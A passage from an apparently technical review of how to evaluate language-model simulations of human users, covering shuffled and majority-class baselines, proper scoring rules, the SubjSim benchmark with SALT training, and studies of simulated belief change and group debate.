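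Fine-tuning on human answers improved the spread of predictions but made nearly everything else worse, so checking only the spread would have been misleading. In the Megastudy, the untuned model's predictions varied 63 per cent as much as human answers on the typical question, and the fine-tuned model's varied 93 per cent as much. But de-meaned R² fell from 4.44 to 2.31 per cent, and the average gap between predicted and human question averages grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100. Formatting may partly explain the size of that gap, since it was only 9.5 points in a version that had to answer in a fixed format. However, that version still did worse on individuals than an untuned model at the same temperature.

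SocSci210 shows why it matters to test a model on studies it has not seen in training. One fine-tuned model had a de-meaned R² of 7.57 per cent on studies it had seen in training but only 0.73 per cent on new ones. GPT-4o-mini, with no fine-tuning, scored 1.50 and 1.77 per cent on the same two sets.

### The same test for stance and intent

Stance and intent have classes instead of numbers, so the counterpart of the question average is the event's majority class, the constant answer that beat HiSim's accuracy on every dimension. With P(c) and Q(c) again for the real and simulated shares of class c, the two baselines are

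accuracy of the majority class = largest P(c)
average accuracy after shuffling = Σ P(c) × Q(c)

Suppose 60 of 100 real users oppose a proposal, 30 are neutral and 10 support it. One simulator produces varied users, and another cautiously makes almost everyone an opponent:

| | Varied simulator | Cautious simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated opponents, neutral users, supporters | 60, 30, 10 | 95, 5, 0 |
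| Accuracy | 58% | 63% |
| Gain over the majority class (60%) | −2 points | +3 points |
| Average accuracy after shuffling | 46% | 58.5% |
| Gain over shuffled users | +12 points | +4.5 points |

The cautious simulator is more accurate, but the varied one's labels contain more information about who holds which view. A study should report both gains, because the gain over the majority class shows whether the simulator does better than always guessing the most common label, while the gain over shuffled users shows whether differences between simulated users correspond to differences between real ones. The gain over shuffled users, expressed as Cohen's kappa, is 0.22 for the varied simulator and 0.11 for the cautious one.

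If all simulated users behave alike, shuffling changes nothing and the gain is zero. This is a realistic danger. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The real users behaved in clearly distinct ways, while the simulated users' behaviour overlapped heavily and drifted towards a "positive average person".

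Researchers have to shuffle within each event. If one event has 90 per cent opponents and another of equal size has 90 per cent supporters, a simulator that gives everyone the majority class of their event is 90 per cent accurate. Shuffling across both events would cut its accuracy to 50 per cent, an apparent gain of 40 points for a simulator that can't tell any two users in an event apart. Small events also need many shuffles to show how much accuracy varies by chance, which with 250 users can easily be a few points either way.

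A baseline that predicts the majority class of the whole event uses information that a simulator lacks while the event is still under way. MF-LLM starts from a warm-up of real comments, so the most common class among those comments would be a fairer baseline. For intent, plain reposts may make "promotion" the majority class, which is a reason to calculate the baseline with and without them.

Macro F1 also needs a baseline, as HiSim's stance scores showed. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) hides a Reddit user's last message, has a model infer their stance, and uses macro F1 as a main score. In the example above, labeling everyone an opponent would give a macro F1 of 0.25.

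### Giving the simulator someone else's history

Researchers can also change the input instead of shuffling the outputs. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) used GPT-4 to write comments in the role of Reddit users from the time of the 2016 US election. As a null model, it ran the same prompt without the user's past comments. Researchers can also supply a different user's history and see how far accuracy falls.

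Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, show why that fall can mislead. Their model sorts a news article into one of 15 categories, with up to six earlier articles from the same user as context. Its accuracy depended on the history as follows:

| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
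| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| None, always guessing the commonest category | 47.6% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowers the score by 10 points. Losing personal information may not explain the whole drop, because a random user usually writes about other subjects, so their history also gives the model misleading topics. A model given the user's own history scores only 2.3 points higher than one trained to work without histories. For users who weren't in the training data, using their own history instead of a similar user's raised the score by 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

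The same could happen with stance. If a simulated user who has complained about pensions for years receives a football fan's history, the replies may get worse because they are about football. A fairer swap would use the history of someone who posts about the same subjects but takes different positions, and would include only users the simulator hadn't seen in training.

### How much of an answer is personal

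One defence of these simulators is that some answers contain little stable personal signal, so nobody could predict them. People tick a box carelessly or feel differently a month later. Using questions that Twin-2K-500 asked twice, typically about four weeks apart, Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61.2 per cent of the variation in deviations was stable and 38.8 per cent was noise.

This explains why the question average comes so close to the human retest. If the variance of people's deviations from the question average is 1, predicting that average gives a mean squared error of 1. The original answer and the retest both contain noise, so the retest's error is 2 × 0.388 = 0.78. Predicting each person's stable answer would give an error of 0.39. A sufficiently good simulator could therefore predict people's answers better than they repeat them, which means the retest is not a true ceiling.

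Most of the stable part depends on the question. In the four-person example, Dan is one point above average on every question, which is a general tendency. Ana is below average on taxes and above average on cars and hospitals, so her difference from the average depends on the question. The next table divides the variation this way and shows how much of the question-specific part GPT-4.1-mini and people's own earlier answers could predict. All figures are percentages of the variation within each set.

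| Questions | General tendency | Question-specific | Noise | Question-specific part predicted by the model | Predicted by the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 18.9 | 55.7 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Guesses of public support for them | 18.9 | 33.9 | 47.2 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| The other 29 questions | 2.6 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The reply is partly right, because noise is a quarter of the variation in people's own policy views but nearly half in the other sets. But noise can't account for most of the shortfall. On the other 29 questions, the question-specific part was about as large as it was for policy views, and the model predicted less than a hundredth of it. Over all the questions, noise makes up about two fifths of what the model missed. The true share may be somewhat higher, because participants who remembered their first answers would have made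 their opinions look more stable than they were.

The model did best where its information was closely related to the question. The same pattern appears in ANES, where squared correlations were about 20 per cent for party and ideology but 0.05 per cent for patriotism. A simulator of political comments may therefore have a good deal of relevant information if it receives a user's earlier political posts, and much less if it receives only a location, a gender and a follower count, as in MF-LLM.

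Nobody has run a retest of this kind for comments on an event. The stable share could well be lower than in a survey, since the same user might post an angry reply in the morning and scroll past the story in the evening. Researchers could get a rough estimate by checking how much more often two comments on similar events receive the same stance label when they come from one user than when they come from two. Without such an estimate, a small gain over shuffled users could mean either that the simulator is poor or that people's reactions to the event hardly depended on who they were.

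## SubjSim: scoring against a person's range of likely answers

A person's own answers vary, which is a problem for every score that compares a simulated user with a single recorded action. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* assumes that a person in a given situation has several likely responses, each with its own probability, and that the record contains one sample of these. A simulated user whose response differs from the record may therefore still be a good copy of the person.

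Suppose a user reads about a plan to raise the retirement age. On comparable occasions she would oppose it 50 per cent of the time, take a neutral line 30 per cent of the time and support it 20 per cent of the time. A perfect simulator has exactly these probabilities. If it generates one comment, the stance of that comment matches the recorded one with probability

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

A caricature that always opposes the plan matches her answer 50 per cent of the time, even though its total variation distance from her real probabilities is ½ (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5. It therefore has a higher match rate than the perfect simulator, and testing more users like her would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

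### Ties and reversals

The paper analyses a different form of accuracy, which compares the record with the simulator's most probable action instead of a randomly generated one. It works through three cases in which a researcher compares two simulators on one record.

Simulators with the same top action get the same score, so the perfect simulator and the caricature, which both favour opposition, tie on every record. With K equally likely actions, tied simulators can differ in total variation by as much as 1 − 1/K.

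Two simulators with different top actions both score zero if neither action matches the record. For example, if the user happened to support the plan, the perfect simulator scores zero, and so does one that always answers "neutral", whose distance from the truth is 0.7.

When only one of two simulators has a top action that matches what the user did, accuracy favours that simulator, even if it is the worse one. For example, on the 30 per cent of occasions when the user is neutral, the always-neutral simulator scores 1 and the perfect one scores 0.

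This last reversal is bad luck, and averaging over many records removes it. The always-neutral simulator then scores 30 per cent and the perfect one 50 per cent, which no simulator can beat. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by stating the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse on average. Accuracy of the top action is proper but not strictly proper. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) classes it as not proper, which is a little too harsh.)

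The match rate of one generated comment isn't a proper scoring rule. It equals the probability the simulator gave the recorded class, which Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score. They show that this score encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the most likely outcomes. This matters more for social media simulations than the paper's three cases do, because HiSim and *EcoLANG* both score one generated action per user.

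Even the proper version can rank two imperfect simulators in the wrong order, however many records there are. For example, a simulator that gives opposition, neutrality and support probabilities of 40, 45 and 15 per cent is only 0.15 away from the truth. It scores 30 per cent because its top action is "neutral", while the caricature scores 50 per cent.

Real survey data contain similar conflicts. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines. On the question about confidence in federal oversight, writing the prompt as a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual answers but moved its totals further from the real ones. Agreement was measured by a version of kappa that penalises large misses more. The gain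 was small (0.046), and the average squared error rose slightly, so the predictions had not become more accurate. The other two models' totals did not get worse in this way.

### How variable one person is

To measure how spread out a person's likely answers are, the paper defines a subjectivity coefficient from their entropy. With p(c) for the probability that this person chooses class c in this situation, and K for the number of classes, the normalised version is

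s = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log K

It is 0 for someone who would always respond in the same way and 1 for someone equally likely to choose any of the options. The user with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent has a coefficient of 0.94. With 90, 5 and 5 per cent it would be 0.36. (The paper also defines a version without the division, whose sign is reversed so that it runs from −log K to 0.)

The coefficient is unrelated to the subjectivity label that MF-LLM's annotator gives a comment. Someone who answers every pension story with "This is an outrage" has a coefficient of 0 because he is entirely predictable, but the annotator would label his comments subjective. The annotator labels a plain repost "objective", even from a user who could just as easily have written an angry reply.

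A person's coefficient also differs from the spread of opinion in a population, because a population can use every answer option even when each member is certain of their own answer. Ahn and colleagues measure that spread by using entropy to calculate how many options a group effectively uses. On the typical question in Twin-2K-500, simulated people effectively used 57 per cent as many options as real people.

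Simulated users often have very little variability of their own. When Huang and Lee submitted each profile ten times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave nearly identical answers each time, with a consistency of 0.97 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent, at 0.60 and 0.77 on the two questions. The researchers had set a low temperature, 0.2, which accounts for some of this. But a simulated user who never wavers is the caricature from the retirement example, and it can be badly wrong about a person with a high coefficient. The paper proves that any simulator that puts all its probability on one action has a total variation distance of at least

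(s log K − log 2) / log (K − 1)

for three or more options. For the retirement example this gives 0.49, close to the caricature's actual distance of 0.5.

### Log loss and the Brier score

SubjSim concludes that one recorded answer is weak evidence of a simulator's fidelity, and that ranking two simulators reliably would take on the order of K²ˢ answers from the same person in the same situation. The proof of that figure covers a single situation, but a test set contains hundreds or thousands, and with a suitable score the random variation in individual answers averages out across them.

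Two such scores use the probability q(c) that the simulator gives to each class. With o(c) equal to 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others,

log loss = −ln q(recorded class)
Brier score = Σ (o(c) − q(c))²

Lower values are better for both. Gneiting and Raftery show that both are strictly proper, so only the true probabilities achieve the best average. The table gives the expected scores for the retirement example, with one record per user:

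| Simulator's probabilities (oppose, neutral, support) | Distance from truth (TV) | Accuracy, top action | Match rate, one generated comment | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 (true) | 0 | 50% | 38% | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 40, 45, 15 | 0.15 | 30% | 36.5% | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 98, 1, 1 | 0.48 | 50% | 49.5% | 2.31 | 0.97 |
| 100, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | infinite | 1.00 |

Log loss and the Brier score put the four simulators in the right order, and neither form of accuracy does. For log loss, the reason is that

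expected log loss = entropy of the true probabilities + KL(true, simulated)

The entropy is the same for every simulator, so the difference between two simulators' average log losses estimates the difference in their KL divergence without requiring any user's true probabilities. The true simulator's log loss is only 0.047 per record lower than the second one's, but that difference would still reach about two standard errors after roughly 160 records, each from a different user.

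The failure of accuracy is therefore a reason to change the score while still using datasets with one action per person. The paper notes in an appendix that the usual training objective, which is also log loss, would lead to the true distribution if there were repeated observations.

The meaning of a log score depends on whose probabilities go into the logarithm. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) places language models in psychological tasks and scores their actions by the probability that a network trained on human choices gives them. This is the reverse of log loss, which scores human choices by the probability the model gives them. The paper points out that an agent can score higher by always making the most common human choice than by varying as people do. In the retirement example, the caricature would score ln 0.5 = −0.69 and the perfect simulator −1.03, where higher is better.

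Simulators that write comments don't directly supply a probability for each class. MF-LLM's token likelihood is also a log loss, but it scores the exact words, and many different comments can express the same stance. The practical solution is to generate several comments for the same user and situation, label them all, and use the share in each class as its probability. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) estimated log loss this way on people's choices in psychological experiments, because the probabilities of the models it tested were not consistently available.

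Sampling can again leave some classes empty. A class with a true probability of 5 per cent is missing from 36 per cent of samples of 20 comments, and the log loss is infinite if the real user's action belongs to a missing class. This problem didn't arise in the study just mentioned, because every recorded human choice appeared at least once. The Brier score stays finite, but estimating the probabilities from m comments raises it on average by (1 − Σ q(c)²) / m. With 20 comments, the perfect simulator's score would rise by 0.03, nearly the whole difference between the first two rows of the table. Researchers can estimate this excess from the sample and subtract it.

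The choice between the two scores depends partly on how bad a confident mistake is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives the example of a 99 per cent forecast for an event that doesn't happen. The log loss is 4.6, while the Brier score is 0.98 out of a possible 1 in the version for yes-or-no events. The choice also affects training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five different proper scores to train models to forecast real-world events. Training on log loss gave the best calibration, meaning that events forecast at, say, 70 per cent happened closest to 70 per cent of the time. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score.

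### Asking people to divide up balls

The SubjSim benchmark compares simulators directly with people's probabilities. Its developers recruited 193 mostly young, well-educated people through a university forum in China and collected 30 facts about each, such as employment status and whether they were an only child. Everyone then answered 100 questions drawn from established surveys, such as which occupational group they trusted most. The questions all have unordered options and no factually correct answer.

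For each question, participants divided balls among the options according to how likely they were to choose each. They had 10 balls for questions with two options, 12 for three or four, 15 for five and 20 for more. For example, dividing 12 balls into 6, 4 and 2 gives probabilities of 50, 33 and 17 per cent. This produced 19,300 probability distributions, one for each participant's response to a question.

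The researchers acknowledge that stated likelihoods are not the same as repeated behaviour. They chose the balls because asking someone the same question many times would change the answers through memory, fatigue and further thought. But participants may have used the balls to express something other than likelihood. For example, when asked for the biggest problem with the healthcare system, a person who puts six balls on high costs, four on uneven resources and two on over-prescription may be rating how serious each problem is, and might still name costs every time.

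Asking each question twice would be enough to test whether the balls describe behaviour. If they do, a person who allocated 6, 4 and 2 balls to three answers should give the same answer both times with probability 0.5² + 0.33² + 0.17² = 0.39. Across many people and questions, the share of answers that match should equal the average of these probabilities. A much higher share would mean that people are more predictable than their allocations imply.

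Researchers have collected repeated answers from real people for other surveys. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey in each person's place. The model's answers matched the person's own 68.85 per cent of the time. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their original answers 81.25 per cent of the time.

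These figures limit how much the single-draw argument can excuse. If both answers are independent draws from the same probabilities, the chance of repeating an answer is Σ p(c)², and

Σ p(c)² ≤ largest p(c) ≤ √(Σ p(c)²)

A simulator that always gave each person's most likely answer would therefore have matched between 81 and 90 per cent of the answers. The simulated people got 31 per cent wrong, of which 10 to 19 percentage points were due to chance and the other 12 to 21 were real errors. The split is approximate because memory and real changes of mind both affect a retest.

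### How SALT builds a softer target

Standard fine-tuning raises the probability of the one recorded answer. The paper proves that a model flexible enough to fit every training case separately ends up giving each recorded answer a probability of 1, however much the person's answers vary. The paper's alternative, Subjectivity-Adaptive soft-Label Training (SALT), replaces the single answer with a distribution taken from similar people.

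SALT first groups the training cases by question, so that everyone in a group had the same options. Another language model turns each person's profile into a vector. Around each vector, SALT then draws a neighbourhood of similar profiles with radius

r = C × (K_eff / n)^(1/(d + 2)), where K_eff = (Σ √q(c))²

Here n is the number of people in the group (165 in training), d is the effective number of dimensions along which profiles vary (28), and C is a constant the researchers set to 0.2. K_eff is the effective number of options given the model's current predictions. It is 1 if the model assigns all the probability to one answer, K if it assigns equal probability to every option, and 2.9 for probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

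A person's soft label is the share of their neighbours who gave each answer. If six of ten neighbours chose "television" and four chose "news apps", the label is 60 per cent "television" and 40 per cent "news apps". Training reduces the KL divergence between this label and the model's prediction. SALT recalculates the radii and the labels every 30 steps.

A larger radius brings more answers into the neighbourhood, which reduces chance error, but it also brings in people who are less alike. According to the paper's mathematics, more variable people should have larger neighbourhoods, because estimating a spread-out distribution takes more answers.

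The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 85 per cent of the participants and tested it on the remaining 28 people, who had answered the same questions. The table compares the predictions with the distributions from the balls:

| Training | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.280 | 0.285 | 0.575 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 1.287 | 0.152 | 0.395 |
| Soft labels from everyone who answered the question | 0.388 | 0.093 | 0.307 |
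| Soft labels from a fixed number of neighbours (3) | 0.365 | 0.093 | 0.308 |
| SALT with K_eff fixed at 2 | 0.315 | 0.090 | 0.284 |
| SALT | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.272 |

Compared with standard fine-tuning, SALT lowers KL divergence by 77.6 per cent, Jensen–Shannon divergence by 45.9 per cent and total variation by 31.2 per cent. KL improves the most because it heavily penalises probabilities near zero, which standard fine-tuning produces. In the third of the questions where people's answers varied most, SALT lowers KL by 96.9 per cent. In the third where they varied least, it still improves KL but does worse than standard fine-tuning on the other two measures, because pooling adds uncertainty to answers that were already clear.

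The tests don't include a simpler baseline, such as standard fine-tuning that stops earlier or uses a higher temperature to soften its predictions. Either could reduce the overconfidence without using neighbours.

The benefit of the adaptive radius is also puzzling. Because of the exponent 1/30, the radius for a question with four options can vary by only 5 per cent between a completely certain person and a completely undecided one. Fixing K_eff at 2 would change the radius by about 2 per cent at most, yet fixing it raised KL by 0.027. Tripling every radius by raising C from 0.1 to 0.3 changed KL by only about 0.003. These results are hard to reconcile if the program follows the printed formula, and the researchers have not yet released the code.

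### What the training labels leave out

The paper's argument is about random draws, but each of its training labels is the option that received the most balls for that person and question. A perfect simulator would therefore match every label except in ties, so the benchmark can't produce the reversal that the paper warns about.

The choice of labels also affects SALT. Suppose 100 neighbours each have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent for three answers. Pooling one random draw from each would give a split near 50, 30 and 20, but pooling each neighbour's most likely answer gives 100, 0 and 0. SALT's soft labels are thus spread out only where neighbours differ in their most likely answer, and the paper's error bound doesn't cover the experiment because it assumes random draws.

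The same goes for standard fine-tuning, which was trained without anyone's second choice. The researchers could fix this by picking one ball at random from each allocation and using its option as the label. That would reproduce the situation described in the paper's introduction, and it might narrow or widen SALT's lead.

### Pooled answers and personal differences

SALT's soft labels may describe a group rather than a person. For example, one of SubjSim's questions is whether there is life after death. In a group of 100 people with identical profiles, half might be certain that there is and half certain that there isn't, so each person would have a subjectivity coefficient of 0. In another group of 100, everyone might be undecided and equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", so each would have a coefficient of 1. If each person answered once, both groups would give about 50 of each answer,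 and SALT would assign everyone a soft label of 50% "yes" and 50% "no". In the first group, that label would differ by 0.5 from each person's actual probability of answering "yes".

Log loss on single records can't distinguish these groups either, because 50/50 is the best possible prediction in both cases for a simulator that receives only the profile. Distinguishing them requires repeated answers from each person, or information that separates the believers from the sceptics, such as earlier posts.

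The paper does include the equivalent of a question-average baseline, but presents it as a variant of SALT rather than a rival method. This variant, shown in the table, pools everyone who answered the question, regardless of profile. It achieves 90 per cent of SALT's improvement in KL over standard fine-tuning, and 72 per cent of the improvement in total variation. Most of SALT's gain therefore comes from replacing overconfident predictions with the question's overall distribution of answers, which requires no information about the person.

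SALT beats this version by 26 per cent on KL and 11 per cent on total variation, so its predictions probably do contain some information specific to the person. On total variation, pooling only the three most similar people was no better than pooling everyone, which suggests that the 30 facts are weakly related to most of the answers. The researchers calculated their narrow margins of error by resampling the 2,800 test cases as if these were independent. The cases come from only 28 people, so the results for another 28 could differ by more than the margins imply. Shuffling SALT's predictions among the test participants, one question at a time, would directly measure how much of the predictions is specific to the person.

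SubjSim tests new people on familiar questions. A social media simulator usually has the opposite problem, because each new event raises a question that nobody has answered before. As with the majority class, the baseline would then have to come from the first comments in the thread, using each class's share of those comments as its predicted probability. If a simulated user has a better log loss than this baseline on the later comments, it must have captured information about the individual users or about how the discussion was changing.

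## Belief change, reworded contexts and real purchases: testing how simulated users respond

Each real user read and responded to one version of a thread, so the records don't separate the user's own views from the effect of what they had just read, and a perfect score against those records wouldn't separate them either.

Suppose 50 opponents of a policy post in threads hostile to it, and 50 supporters post in threads friendly to it. One simulator copies the tone of the thread, and another repeats the stance of the user's earlier posts. Both classify all 100 users correctly. If the two groups swap threads, the first simulator reverses every stance and the second changes none. Real people would probably do something in between, but researchers can't determine which simulator comes closer by scoring them on the original posts.

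A test of reactions therefore needs two situations, A and B:

reaction error = (simulated response in B − simulated response in A) − (real response in B − real response in A)

Researchers can collect both responses from each person when A and B are the moments before and after reading something. If A and B are two versions of a message, researchers have to assign the versions at random and compare group averages, because reading one version can affect how a person responds to the other. In the cooperation game, one simulation's cooperation rates looked acceptable, but comparing two conditions showed that the rates moved in the wrong direction on one network.

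### Opinions before and after three Reddit comments

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments, and rated the statement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

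Six language models then simulated each participant. They received the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first rating, and the same comments, then predicted the second rating and the ranking. Because the participants gave the ratings themselves, these scores avoid the annotator errors that affect belief labels on rumour threads.

| Model | Average simulated minus real final rating | p-value | Average rank correlation with the person |
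|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | below 0.001 | −0.036 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.073 | 0.017 | −0.019 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.058 | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.055 | 0.082 | −0.023 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.021 | 0.520 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.011 | 0.752 | −0.002 |

The researchers tested six models, so they counted only p-values below 0.0083 as significant. At that threshold, only Llama failed. They present this as a test of individuals because it subtracts each person's rating from that of their simulated copy. But the average of these differences equals the difference between the two averages, so shuffling the simulated ratings among people wouldn't change it. The pairing affects only the p-value, so a model can pass without matching any individual.

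The distributions matched less well. In a separate test, all six distributions differed significantly from the human one, although according to the paper's abstract, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 mini matched it. Most of the models gave too many neutral ratings and too few extreme ones.

### What the real starting point gives away

The comments changed the overall distribution of opinions only slightly, so a simulator that is given everyone's first rating can score well by repeating those ratings. Suppose that after reading the comments, 15 of 100 people move up one step, 15 move down one step and 70 don't change. A program that repeats each first rating gets the final average right and classifies 70 people correctly, but it predicts none of the 30 changes.

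Pohl and colleagues also report the mean absolute error for two further families of models. Unlike the test of averages, this measure compares each person with their copy. The lowest error was 0.69 for Gemma 4 and 0.78 for Qwen3.5, each from the family's largest model that uses all its parameters for every word. Larger models generally had lower error, but size had no consistent relation to whether a model passed the test of averages. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, passed that test, while the largest, with 122 billion, failed.

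The program that repeats each first rating would be a useful baseline here, because its mean absolute error is the average distance that people moved. The study reports a standard deviation of 0.87 for this distance. That would fit, for example, 62 people in 100 not moving, 20 moving one step, 14 moving two and 4 moving three. The program's error would then be 0.60, lower than that of any model. The true split may be different, but anyone can calculate it from the researchers' published data.

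In another experiment, the models generated the first ratings from the rest of each profile. All six produced the wrong distribution of starting opinions and then missed the average final rating. Much of their earlier success therefore came from being given the real first ratings.

The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but usually by less, so the average size of a change was only slightly too large. Aggregate results could therefore look right while misrepresenting almost everyone, since real participants mostly either kept their opinion or changed it substantially.

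The wording of the statements provides a test with two randomly assigned versions. Half the participants rated a statement in favour of a basic income, and the other half rated the opposite statement. The table shows how support for a basic income changed after people and models read the comments:

| | Rated the statement in favour | Rated the statement against | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
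| People | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.50 | −0.13 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.54 | −0.05 | −0.49 |

Averaged over the two wordings, support fell by about 0.40 among people, 0.32 for Claude and 0.30 for Gemini, which is reasonably close. But the models' reactions depended heavily on the wording, while people's did not. The reaction error is −0.30 for Claude and −0.42 for Gemini, larger in magnitude than their errors in average final rating across the three topics combined.

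The near-zero rank correlations are harder to interpret. For three comments, the correlation is the number of pairs that the person and the model put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by three. People disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, so even another person might have scored close to zero. The same correlation between participants who read the same comments would show how well a simulator could do. Each model also tended to favour the same comments whoever it was playing, which is a clearer fault.

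Removing demographics and personality from the profiles made no consistent difference to the average final rating, but comparing averages can't show whether this information helps a model predict individuals. The human data provide better evidence. Apart from one category of employment status, these traits barely predicted how people's opinions changed, so even perfect information about them would do little to help a model predict a person's reaction.

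### When the model also supplies the starting belief

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) is a separate study of much the same question, with different participants, topics and models. It reused data from 341 people in an online network experiment. In each of three rounds, participants rated from 0 to 4 how much they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel. They then saw other people's ratings and reasons, could revise their own rating, and chose whom to follow.

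Twelve open-weight models simulated these participants using only their demographics and personality. Each model revised the first rating it had generated, not the participant's real one.

The researchers split the human ratings at random into two halves to see what a good match would look like. The KL divergence between the halves was 0.006 and the Wasserstein distance was 0.064. No model came near either figure. Llama 3 70B nearly matched the human average (2.21 vs. 2.25) and standard deviation (1.22 vs. 1.25), yet its KL divergence was 0.213 and its Wasserstein distance was 0.283.

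Llama 3.3 70B had the highest correlation with individual first ratings, at 0.31, but on both distances its distribution was further from the human one than those of the three other Llama models. All six reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) gave the statements lower belief ratings than people did. Two thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at recognising them. That ability can make a model worse at simulating people who don't know the facts.

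A wrong start also makes the next step hard to judge. Suppose a person moves a quarter of the way towards the average rating of their peers, and the simulator follows exactly the same rule:

change = ¼ × (peers' average − own first rating)

If the person and the peers are all at 3, the person doesn't move. If the simulator wrongly starts the person at 1, the simulated person moves up by 0.5, so the change is wrong even though the rule is right. Proma and colleagues found only weak correlations between real and simulated changes, and their design can't distinguish errors in the rule from errors in the starting rating. Giving the models the real first rating, as Pohl and colleagues did, would test the rule alone. A simulation without access to real opinions needs to get both the starting rating and the rule right.

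The models appeared to do better at choosing whom to follow. The average rating of the people they chose correlated strongly with the average rating of the people their human counterparts chose, but both picked from the same list of candidates. If one list contains mostly believers and another mostly doubters, even random choices from them will correlate. Compared with real participants, seven of the nine models tested at this stage chose people whose views were further from their own first rating.

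### Four people in a debate

In the studies so far, simulated users reacted to messages by real people. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected conversations in which both sides could respond. They put 2,792 Americans into 797 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 controversial topics. Participants first rated their opinion privately from −2.5 to +2.5. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes with a different member of the group. At the end, they privately rated their opinion again.

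The researchers scored single messages in three settings, each with less real context than the one before. Every setting includes the participant's demographics, first private opinion and first post. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that scored best overall among the six they tested, had these results on seven topics that many groups discussed:

| Context from later posts and chats | Average stance error | Similarity of meaning | Messages on topic |
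|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts and real chat so far | 1.13 | 0.49 | 91% |
| Real posts, simulated chat | 1.25 | 0.42 | 71% |
| Simulated posts and chat | 1.30 | 0.41 | 69% |

Real participants stayed on topic in only 58 per cent of their messages. The stance scale spans five points, and an error of 1.13 is only modestly better than guessing. If real stances were spread evenly over the six possible values, a simulator that always leaned slightly to one side would have an average error of 1.5.

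In the first setting, the real conversation reveals what the person thinks. Removing both the demographics and the first private opinion lowered the stance error slightly, from 1.12 to 1.09. In the second setting, where the model generated the chat, the same removal raised the error from 1.24 to 1.34. A good score with real context therefore partly reflects how well the model reads the conversation.

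For the group test, Chuang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini in the third setting. Their statistics imply a sample of 31 groups. Average private opinion didn't change significantly in real or simulated groups, but private opinions converged within simulated groups while staying as far apart as before in real ones. Comparing only the averages would have missed this difference. The simulated groups' public posts also converged and became more favourable to the statement under debate.

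### Regression to the mean and partner influence

The researchers correlated each person's change in opinion with their starting opinion. The correlation was negative, so people with extreme opinions tended to move towards the middle. This is regression to the mean, which doesn't require persuasion. Ratings depend partly on chance factors, such as a passing mood, and the highest ratings are disproportionately those that chance has pushed up. The people who gave them will on average give lower ratings next time.

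If opinions are as spread out at the end as at the start, and ρ is the correlation between a person's first and last ratings, then

correlation of change with starting opinion = −√((1 − ρ) / 2)

The human correlation for private opinions was −0.45, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. Real groups could keep their spread despite this inward movement because other people moved outwards. Simulated groups had too little outward movement.

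The study measures partner influence by correlating a person's change with the gap between their first partner's opinion and their own. This measure also picks up regression to the mean, because the person's own starting opinion is part of the gap. Someone who starts high by chance will usually have a lower partner and will usually come down later, even if the two never speak. Let r be the correlation between change and starting opinion. If partners' opinions vary as much as the person's own and are unrelated to it, the correlation to expect without any influence is

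|r| / √2

The last column of the table applies this formula to the reported correlations.

| Opinion | Users | Change and starting opinion | Change and gap to partner | Gap correlation expected without influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | real | −0.42 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Public posts | simulated | −0.53 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Private ratings | real | −0.45 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Private ratings | simulated | −0.63 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

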